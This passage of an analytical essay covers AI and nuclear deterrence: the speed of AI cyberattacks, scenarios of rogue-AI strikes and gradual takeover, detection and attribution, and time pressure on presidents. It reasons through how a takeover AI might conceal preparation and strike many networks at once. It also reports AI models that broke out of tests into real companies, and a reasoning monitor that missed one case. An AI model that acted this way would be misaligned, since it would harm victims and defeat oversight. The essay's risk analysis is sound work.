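| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that several test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. One of the usual Windows defences was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also let the models reach some internal systems earlier than AISI intended. However, AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

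The 15.4-hour figure is not an estimate of how long GPT-6.2 Astra would need to cut off a nuclear arsenal, because launch systems are supposed to be isolated from public networks and the simulated company was small. The times do suggest that current models need hours rather than seconds to compromise a hardened network they have never seen. The Slammer worm spread in minutes because someone had already found the flaw it exploited.

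A few hours would be enough for defenders to stop the intruder if they noticed it and responded at once. In September 2026 AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that reports security flaws. Columbus writes that the group took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have finished well before then. The group's volunteers had to gather in person, so a professional team on duty would probably respond much faster.

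### Moving things in the physical world

AI control does not make a missile or drone fly faster. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes two hours to cover 200 kilometres whether a person or an AI pilots it, and afterwards it still needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Making machines faster would also take much more energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An object moving 100 times faster carries 10,000 times as much energy, and existing drones and factory robots would break long before reaching that speed.

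Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for computers with many processors, gives the overall gain. If thinking takes up a share p of a job and becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

An operation might need 90 hours of planning and 10 hours of driving, loading and flying. An AI that plans 100 times faster would finish in 10.9 hours, about nine times sooner. One that plans 10 million times faster would still need 10 hours. The AI could save more time by finding a plan with less driving, and a very capable planner might save much more. But that advantage would come from intelligence rather than speed, so a slow planner with enough time could have it too.

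Disarming a nuclear state involves a lot of physical work. The table uses the United States as its example.

| What the country needs in order to retaliate | What the attacker would have to do | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Destroy about 400 hardened silos, or stop the crews from launching | A missile flight of up to 30 minutes, or the time to get into isolated control systems |
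| Submarines at sea | Find and sink every armed submarine | Ships and aircraft searching an ocean |
| Bombers | Destroy them before their crews can arm them and take off | Missile or drone flight to each airfield |
| Someone with authority to order a launch | Kill or cut off the president and every successor | Reaching people in many places at nearly the same moment |
| Links from that person to the crews | Break every channel, including radio, satellites and aircraft, and keep them broken | The time the crews are able to wait |

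An attacker needs to do only one of three things in the table: destroy all the weapons, remove everyone who can order a launch, or break all the links that carry the order. Destroying the weapons is the slowest route, and it works only if the attacker can find the submarines. Breaking the links looks fastest, but submarines can wait weeks for an order, so cutting the links for an hour helps only if the attacker finishes the rest of the attack within that hour.

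The attacker also needs to be very thorough. If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of 400 silos, and the outcomes are independent, four missiles survive on average. The chance that none survive is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. An attack through networks may have a better chance, because the outcomes need not be independent. If all 400 silos share a flaw in their equipment, the attacker needs to find it only once, as Slammer's author did. How much an AI could gain from speed therefore depends heavily on whether a country's weapons and communications share flaws, which outsiders do not know.

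Unlike a state that attacks with the help of AI, a rogue AI starts without missiles, aircraft or a trained army. People discussing Critch's argument suggested that such an AI could earn money online, set up companies and hire employees who had never met their boss. These employees could do physical work for the AI, but only at human speed. The AI could instead take over someone else's weapons, but it would then have to break into two well-guarded military systems rather than one.

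### Sudden strikes

An AI might attack within hours or days of deciding to, using whatever systems it could reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that a model that expects its developers to replace it within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning, since it will not be around for a better chance. Such an AI is hard to deter because it loses a great deal by waiting. Others expect early attempts because AI may become superhuman at hacking before it becomes good at long-term strategy.

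One objection is that an AI able to plan an attack on a nuclear state should also be able to see how unlikely the attack is to work. This is a good reason to doubt that a calm, well-informed AI would try, but it is less reassuring if the AI overestimates its abilities or has only weeks left to act.

In a sudden strike, the time for a human decision probably starts at the first break-in, because the attacker has to explore, break in and do its damage in one short period, with little time to hide its tracks. If it needed 15 hours to get into the systems that mattered, and the defenders could detect it in the first hour, T would be about 14 hours, far longer than a president gets under launch on warning. An improvised attack by a very fast AI could therefore leave more time for a human decision than a missile attack does.

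### Fast strikes after long preparation

Many writers expect a capable AI to wait before attacking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover in which the AI hides its intentions while it prepares and strikes only when it no longer needs secrecy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, warned in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if humanity lost to such a system, everyone on Earth could fall dead within the same second. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), AIs cooperate for years while they build a robot economy, then kill most people within hours.

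If people would shut an AI down once they learned its goals, and its position improves over time, it does best to behave well until it is confident of winning. Human attackers already prepare this way. American security agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

Preparation also lets an attacker damage many networks at once, even if it gets into them at different times. Suppose it needs to get into ten networks, and each takes a median of 15.4 hours, as in AISI's test. If the times are independent, the chance that it is inside all ten after 15.4 hours is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it damages each network as soon as it gets in, it will alert the defenders while it is still working on the others. It can avoid this by waiting quietly until it is inside all ten, then damaging them all in the same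 second.

The human clock could then start at very different times. Say the AI prepares for six months and its strike takes 10 minutes. If its preparations leave a sign that people could spot a month before the strike, T is a month. If they leave none, T is 10 minutes at most, and the response chain has to be faster than the one for nuclear missiles. In that case, the AI's thinking speed hardly matters, whether it is 20 times or 10 million times faster than a person's, because the AI finished planning before the clock started. Its speed matters again only if the defenders do something it had not planned for.

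But waiting is risky for the AI. If there is a 1% chance each week that someone discovers its preparations, the chance of discovery is 23% after six months and 65% after two years. Its developers may also replace it, or a rival AI may overtake it. The AI has to weigh a better-prepared strike against the risk of never making one, so it can be sensible either to hurry, as Ord's AI does, or to wait, as Bostrom's does.

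### Gradual takeovers

One AI or many could also gain control without a strike. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, and slowly lose the ability to steer society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They expect that as AI replaces these people, institutions will have less reason to care what humans want, even if no AI plans or wants this outcome.

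People have plenty of time to decide here, since T might be decades, but no event prompts them to start. Suppose they would retaliate if they lost 30% of their control over important decisions in one year, but they lose only 3% a year and compare each year with the one before. After 20 years they have lost 46%, and no single year's loss has been large enough to make them retaliate. Thomas Schelling described the same weakness in threats between states, where an opponent can take a series of steps that are each too small to be worth a war.

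It is also unclear whom the threat would target. People choose to adopt most of these systems because they are useful, and the systems may break no rules. A country could set a limit in advance, for example that no AI may run its nuclear communications, and count its time to respond from any breach. This would work best against changes made in one identifiable step. It would do little if an officer still had to approve every message but had stopped reading them.

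One scenario in Christiano's essay ends abruptly. Some of the AI systems that society relies on seek influence for its own sake, and behave well because that is how they keep it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disables the usual controls, and many systems fail or defect at about the same time. People would finally have an event to respond to, but the warning sensors and communications they needed might be among the systems that had failed.

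## Detecting an attack and identifying the attacker

In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects a missile's heat about a minute after launch. The heat also shows where the missile took off. A launch from a Russian silo field more or less identifies the attacker, but a missile launched from a submarine in mid-ocean is harder to trace.

An attack through software may be hard to detect, because an intruder with a stolen password can send the same commands that an administrator sends every day. Even when something breaks, the cause may be unclear. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off the US Air Force's normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes, which is longer than a Russian missile takes to arrive. An attack on the missiles' communications might have looked much the same at first.

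If an attacker prepares secretly for months and then strikes within minutes, a defender who wants weeks to respond has to detect the attacker during the preparation.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measures "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hackers a hidden way back into a network, went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

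Spies can go undetected in a network for a long time, partly because they hide in equipment such as routers, which usually cannot run security software. They also prefer real passwords and the network's own tools to malicious programs that a scanner might recognise. Many companies keep their network records for only 90 days, so by the time they find a year-old intrusion they can no longer see how it began.

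The 14-day median is a poor guide to a disarming attack because it includes many attacks by criminals who want their victims to notice them. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock files and demand payment, 44% of victims first heard about the break-in from the attacker. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of all Mandiant's cases. The espionage figures are a better comparison because an AI preparing to disarm a country would have no reason to demand a ransom.

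These figures suggest that an attacker who waits faces a higher risk of discovery than the 1% a week in the earlier example. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 122 days implies a risk of about 4% a week, and an intruder has a 36% chance of staying hidden for six months. If it has to hide in ten networks for that long, and the discoveries are independent, its chance of staying hidden in all of them is about 1 in 30,000. Using the BRICKSTORM average instead raises that chance to only about 1%.

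These odds probably overstate the defender's chances. Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody eventually found. Others might last for years, since Chinese hackers kept their access to American infrastructure for at least five. An AI may also hide better than human spies do, and finding it in one network would not reveal that it is in nine more.

An attacker that does not wait is also hard to catch, because defenders have little time to respond. Criminal groups often divide the work, so that one group breaks in and another does the damage. The median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a more serious attack, although this means more false alarms. Mandiant did not think AI was the direct cause of break-ins in 2025, so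 nearly all of these figures describe human attackers. Google has since investigated a thief whose AI agents compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

### The 2026 break-ins

Several AI companies discovered in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four such cases. In each, a version of its model Claude was taking a "capture the flag" test, in which it had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

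- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and got into a database of customer or business records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked passwords that let Claude into a security company's database.
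- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had not been looking for similar break-ins in its own tests until then, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found the first three cases the next day. The earliest break-ins dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

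The early Opus 4.6 case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The July review had relied on AI agents to search the records, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Google's case came to light through Irregular, which had built the tests for both Google and Anthropic. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, guessing a password in one case and finding passwords in a public collection of code in the other two. Gemini stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Irregular told the AI companies about the problem in late July, and Google publicly confirmed its case on September 18. Google had not thought it needed to disclose the break-ins, according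 to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, also because of a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). It promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), but would not give further details at the time. In an August 7 letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta for a timeline that included when it first detected the activity.

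| Model | Break-in | When a person noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6–8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Claude model | April for the earliest; the July report gives no other dates | July 24 | 12–16 weeks for the earliest; not published for the others |
| Gemini | May | Google heard in late July | About 2–3 months |
| Meta's model | Not published in August | Not published in August | Not published in August |

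In a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's own tests, in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The summary in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the institute's report to August 4 but gives no date for the break-in.

Detection alone took months, even though Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal what it did. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone who noticed within an hour would have had plenty of time to stop it.

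However, hardly anyone was looking. Once Anthropic started looking, it found three cases in a day. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station, reported that Hugging Face, the target of a more sophisticated attack, caught OpenAI's models before they could steal the test answers they were after. Hugging Face's detection seems to have prompted most of the other discoveries, so the delays might have been even longer without it.

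Automatic detection was much faster. PyPI's security systems removed Claude's package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned from its own records, not from the removal, that its model had uploaded the package.

Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the break-ins. Monitors that watch a model as it works, and can block it, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated as true Claude's repeated statements that the internet around it was simulated. A rogue AI running on stolen computers would be harder to catch because its developer would have no monitor there.

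### Working out who did it

An attack that is easy to notice can still be hard to trace. On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine and wrecked computers at companies around the world. Victims noticed within hours, but the British and American governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, nearly eight months later.

Hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company that makes network software. Customers began installing the updates in spring 2020, and a security company discovered the operation that December. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, about four months after the discovery.

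Governments usually decide privately who attacked them before they announce it. A president under attack could act on that private judgement, so the dates of public announcements make attribution look slower than it has to be. Ukraine blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, and American agencies said in early January 2021 that the SolarWinds hackers were probably Russian. But both cases had an obvious suspect, and nobody had to decide within minutes whether to start a war.

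AI removes some of the clues that investigators rely on. Human hackers keep working hours, make mistakes in foreign languages and reuse tools. An AI agent can work all night and write new tools for each victim. Even if investigators recognise the model, they may not know whether a government or a criminal was using it, or whether it was acting without anyone's direction.

If an attacking AI runs on its developer's computers, a government may be able to identify it fastest by calling the developer, which may have records of what the AI did. Anthropic could link the break-ins to particular Claude models almost immediately because it had saved everything they did. Calling the developer would not work if someone had stolen the model or downloaded it freely, or if the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

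Establishing why an AI attacked takes longer. In July Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation, but by September the company had changed its mind about how far to trust that explanation. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during its attack, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. During the attack, Claude had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

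The researchers also went back to points in the run and added stronger hints that the internet was real. Claude became more likely to mention that it might be, but was about as likely to carry on as before. When they added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Claude stopped trying to upload the package there. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic took more than a month to reach this view, with complete records and the model available to question. A government trying to tell an accident from a deliberate attack would probably have neither complete records nor access to the model.

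Uncertain attribution weakens deterrence in two ways. The attacker may escape blame, and an innocent party may get it. Let *a* be the chance that the victim blames the right attacker. The threat then deters only if

a × r > G / (G + L)

If G equals L and r is 0.9, *a* has to be above 0.56. A force that is certain to survive does not change this threshold, though it gives investigators more time.

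Suppose a country expects someone else to attack if it does not, and that it would then have a 30% chance of being blamed. Its expected loss from holding back is 0.3 × 0.9 × L, or 0.27L. This is the loss from waiting, N, in the first section, and it raises the defender's required value of *a* to 0.71. A victim that retaliates on weak evidence gives other countries less reason to hold back, even if it may look tough.

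A capable rogue AI could plant evidence that points to a rival state, and a state could blame its own attack on an AI that had supposedly escaped.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has simulated this kind of crisis with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response.

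Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The share of officials varied a lot between runs. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

The exercise began with a major cyberattack on the United States that hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks in other countries. The players received intelligence about the attack, but it didn't reliably identify the attacker. Their options included shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states.

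The second half was set one week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

In all four runs, the players tried to work out who was responsible, and what they wanted to do depended heavily on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What it would mean for relations with China |
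|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China's participation would be desirable |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close and rapid cooperation |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help lock down networks. If the Americans wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, they would make an enemy of a country whose help they needed and give the AI more time to spread. They might also mistake a Chinese attack for a rogue AI's and share information about their weaknesses with China.

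RAND wrote the one-week gap into the scenario and then told the players the attacker's identity, so the gap is not evidence of how quickly a government could identify an AI attacker. Real investigators might need less time if the AI's developer had good records, or much longer if it had none.

The finding that the players depended on attribution comes from a small exercise. RAND had asked them to consider how to respond when they did not know the attacker, so it is unsurprising that they discussed attribution. The players also worked from options that the designers had prepared, and RAND's analysts drew their conclusions from notes rather than from votes or a controlled comparison. But the conflict between the responses depends little on who took part, because any government that suspected both China and a rogue AI would face it.

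The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. Schelling's premium on haste applies here too, and leaders may also not know whom to act against. Waiting would improve their chance of blaming the right attacker, but would also give that attacker time to strike again.

The players did not think the government could solve this alone. Much of the expertise on AI is in private companies, and the owners of the affected networks would have most of the evidence. The players wanted a way to analyse AI models and trace attacks quickly, possibly through agreements with AI companies. They also wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. The Claude investigation suggests that determining this could be the slowest part, even with the developer's full cooperation.

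### Actions that do not require a culprit

Some of the players' proposals made sense whoever was responsible. They called these "no-regret" responses:

- strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including the communications used to command forces;
- isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

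The term "no-regret" is slightly too generous, because disconnecting a data centre could interrupt hospitals or banks. The players wanted better estimates of the economic side effects and were unsure which infrastructure was most vulnerable. An intruder that sees defenders closing in may use whatever access it already has to do its damage early, so cutting it off in many places at once may be safer than doing so one place at a time.

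Still, people can reconnect a data centre if disconnecting it proves to be a mistake, much as they could call back Wohlstetter's bombers. Leaders can reasonably approve a reversible step on weaker evidence, without first identifying the attacker. They must still detect the attack, so a country that takes four months to notice an intruder will isolate it four months late.

Other ideas would require preparation before a crisis. Players in one run pointed out that a rogue AI might control much of the telephone and internet network, so officials would need a separate way to talk to each other. Players in all four runs wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. The channel would be useful under any of the three explanations in the table, because China could at least use it to deny responsibility and offer evidence, though the Americans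 would still have to decide whether to believe it.

The players also wanted ways to discourage other countries from taking advantage of the chaos. An ordinary threat of retaliation is more promising here, because the United States would know whom it was threatening. It would not need months of computer forensics to identify a country that invaded a neighbour during the crisis.

None of the no-regret measures punishes the original attacker, but they can make an attack less rewarding. Suppose better defences halve the attacker's gain, G, and leave its possible loss, L, unchanged. If G and L were equal before, the threshold for deterrence falls from 0.5 to 0.33. With r at 0.9 and no risk of blaming an innocent country, the defender then needs a 37% chance of identifying the right attacker, compared with 56% before.

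## Human decisions made in minutes

A president who knew who had attacked would still have to choose a response in the time left. No leader has faced that choice with missiles on the way, so the evidence on how people would handle it comes from simulations and surveys.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a disarmament researcher in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's launch codes. The participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, an officer leads the participant to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes (D'Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). This is longer than the seven minutes Blair allows for deliberation, but it includes the time advisers spend talking.

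Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, recalls people shouting through an earpiece and from several screens. Three sheets of paper on the desk set out the options, the mildest of which would kill at least 5 million people and the largest up to 45 million.

Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project, says Weiner and Kütt recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. They ran two controlled observations, which only recorded what participants did, and one experiment. The programme does not say in its summaries what the experiment changed between groups.

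Most participants retaliated, but accounts differ on how many. One press report gave 90% of 79 participants. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's introduction to a later interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large gap between two groups of 79 people, so the figures probably cover different groups or count different things. Kütt's comment that "only very few decided not to respond," which VRScout's *VR Game Lets You Launch (Or Not Launch) A Nuclear Strike* repeats from The Guardian, fits the 90% figure better.

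Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, and kept them closed until December 2025. The archive entry gives no totals. Until someone publishes a count from the transcripts, the safest conclusion is that a clear majority of participants launched.

Weiner told The Guardian that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to get the experience over with. According to Riles, participants fell back on familiar military language and tried to protect weapons rather than people. Many launched even after being warned that the alarm might be false.

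These reasons suggest that the countdown mattered, but the study cannot show that it did. The published descriptions mention no group with more time. Someone who launches within 15 minutes might also launch after a day, because they believe in retaliation or because the only papers on the desk are strike plans. To test the effect of time, researchers could give one group 15 minutes and another two hours, with everything else the same. If 80% of the first group launched and 50% of the second, the deadline would account for the difference.

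Deterrence also requires a high rate of retaliation. If presidents behaved like the participants, willingness, w, would be between 0.67 and 0.9, which is enough to deter when the attacker's gain and loss are equal and the force is certain to survive. But the participants were in virtual reality, where their decisions killed nobody, and they were responding to missiles. A real president who suspected an AI but could not rule out China might be much less willing to launch.

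### How the list of options changes the choice

In her survey experiment, Weiner also found that more people chose not to launch when the survey explicitly offered that option than when it offered only strikes, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose no strike instead. Weiner concludes that people in a crisis may not think of refusing every option their advisers present.

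A less worrying explanation is that respondents may have known all along that they did not want to launch, but felt that the survey required them to pick one of the answers. A president on a conference call has more freedom to object. The remedy in either case is Weiner's proposal that advisers present "no launch" as prominently as any strike, which would take almost no effort. An attacker who learned of the change might expect slightly less retaliation. That would weaken deterrence, but probably only a little for a country whose forces could also retaliate later.

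The options people are given can influence them even when one option is to refuse. The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied this with colleagues including Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents could continue the war or end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die if the war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in half of the surveys and 2 million in the rest.

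Support for the bomb rose with the number of soldiers it would save. But a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero won more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, even though each would save 8,000.

Later in the survey, everyone saw the ground war and both bombs side by side. More people then chose the bomb that would kill 100,000, including many who had rejected a nuclear strike when they had only two choices. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. A shop can use it to sell a large popcorn by putting a slightly cheaper medium one beside it.

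Part of this change may be reasonable, because people who had first seen only the 2-million bomb were then offered an option that would kill far fewer civilians. The decoy effect better explains the change among people who had already turned down the smaller bomb, since the only option added for them was a worse one. But the question also told them that the military had suggested the revised plan, which may have persuaded some of them.

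Slovic and Peterson surveyed people about using nuclear weapons first, in a war the United States was already winning, so their percentages are weak evidence about retaliation. Their method is more relevant here, because respondents read an article and answered questions, and the published design includes no countdown. If an irrelevant option can change people's minds at home, under no apparent time pressure, extra minutes alone are unlikely to protect a president from the same effect.

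In Texas National Security Review's *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI* (2026), Rose McDermott distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow analysis. Intuition usually works well but goes wrong in fairly predictable situations, and she thinks analysis is better for hard decisions with many options and high stakes. Slovic and Lin (2020) go further and suggest that intuition may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. More time lets people analyse a decision, but they may still use that time to justify what they already wanted to do.

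Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options, and adding checklists, independent challengers and deliberate delays. These measures make good sense for a decision that can take an hour, but in Blair's schedule a three-minute checklist would take almost half of the president's time. It would be better to go through most of the checklist before any crisis, for example by settling what evidence would justify a launch.

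### The Pentagon's options for relieving time pressure

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of how to give the president more time to decide. The House had wanted it to look at reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate broadened it to nuclear decisions in general. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) carried out the study at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, and reported it in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

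They divided the decision into three phases. Leaders first assess the situation, then develop and compare courses of action, and finally direct the force, which means getting the president's order to the people who will carry it out. A leader can run short of time in any phase. For example, a president who fears losing contact with the missile crews may feel pressed to decide before the assessment is finished.

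In its study, IDA considered four ways to relieve the pressure. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to an AI attack, which IDA did not examine.

| Way of relieving time pressure | Examples in the IDA study | Likely effect in an AI attack |
|---|---|---|
| Create more time | Notice earlier that an enemy is preparing to attack; improve missile-warning sensors | Could add weeks if defenders find the intruder while it is preparing |
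| Use the time better | A crisis handbook, exercises for senior advisers, shorter briefings, more reliable conference calls | Would reduce confusion, unless the attacker cuts or fakes the calls |
| Reduce the need to decide quickly | Forces that survive an attack; non-nuclear strikes | Could remove the deadline if the links to those forces also survive |
| Give up prompt launch | No nuclear decisions in some or all short time windows | Would prevent a hasty launch, but would give up any force that cannot survive |

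IDA recommended measures of the first three kinds and rejected the fourth. It argued that the ability to launch promptly complicates an enemy's plans and so makes an attack less likely. Without that ability, it said, the president could not launch promptly even in an extreme case, and enemies and allies would know that.

The argument is stronger for prompt launch in general than for launch on warning. IDA's "constrained" windows could last minutes, hours or days. IDA wanted to keep prompt options for three purposes: restoring deterrence after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, destroying enemy weapons before they are fired, and using American weapons before losing them or the means to command them. Only the last requires a launch before incoming warheads land. A country could give up launching on warning and still strike back within an hour of an attack.

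The study also assessed that American forces are highly survivable and that a president would be unlikely to face pressure to use them before losing them. If so, launch on warning protects against a rare situation.

Chambers and colleagues say that more time is only a means to a better decision. Leaders can also go wrong through groupthink, bad assumptions, cognitive biases or too much information. Many people hope AI will help with the last of these.

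### Could AI cut the decision to 90 seconds?

American early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to compress its nuclear decision process "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less."

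The estimate became widely known on 23 November 2026, when The New York Times published a review by its correspondent Chris Buckley of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to the summary in Stanciuc (2026), *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, Chinese researchers worry that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's missiles before China can retaliate. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, notes that the review reports fears and forecasts. It does not show that AI can already locate hidden or mobile missiles.

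*Beijing Sounds the Alarm* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, presents 90 seconds as the time leaders would have left in a nuclear crisis, but the quotation is about how quickly the Americans could decide. A faster American decision would not make an American missile reach China any sooner, though it might give China less warning that an attack was being planned.

Neither Stanciuc nor Noude breaks down the 90 seconds, but Blair's schedule for launch on warning lets readers see which steps could take less time.

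| Step | Time in Blair's schedule | What would limit a faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch | 1 minute | The satellite has to see the heat of the engines |
| Assess the satellite data | Up to 3 minutes | Little, if people accept the computer's judgement; seconds may be enough |
| Notify the president and advisers | 5 minutes | People have to answer the call |
| Brief the president | 1 minute | How quickly people can speak and understand |
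| Confirm with radar | Until minute 15 | The missiles have to come within the radars' view |
| Deliberate | 7 minutes | The president |
| Give and send the order | 3 minutes | Proving the president's identity; sending may take less than a minute |
| Unlock and launch the missiles | 7 minutes | Crew checks and the launch sequence |

If the 90 seconds had to cover everything from the enemy's launch to America's, the satellite would take the first 60, leaving 30 for everything else. No decision aid could fit the remaining steps into 30 seconds with a president and launch crews still involved.

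The claim is more plausible if the time is measured from the satellite's alert to the president's decision. Suppose software needs 5 seconds to assess the data and 15 to get the president on the line. A 30-second briefing, about 75 words at 150 words a minute, leaves 40 seconds for the decision. The president could not wait for radar data or ask an adviser anything that needed a long answer.

So AI might save several minutes on assessment and notification, but most of the rest would have to come from the president spending less time thinking. The "traditional" figures are also close to the flight times of a submarine missile (15 minutes) and an ICBM (30 minutes), so the two researchers may have been comparing the whole warning time with the length of an automated process.

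The United States could instead give the president the minutes it saved. If the briefing ended at minute 3 rather than minute 10, and the order still had to go out at minute 17, the decision window would double from 7 minutes to 14. The president could use the extra time to consult people and ask questions. But the radars would not confirm the attack until minute 15, so a president who insisted on confirmation would still have only two minutes left.

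The time saved would matter more against submarine missiles. If all the silo missiles can launch within five minutes of the order, as Blair wrote, the order has to go out by minute 8 to get them off the ground before a missile with a 13-minute flight arrives. A briefing that ended at minute 3 would leave the president five minutes to decide, or one minute if the missile's flight took nine.

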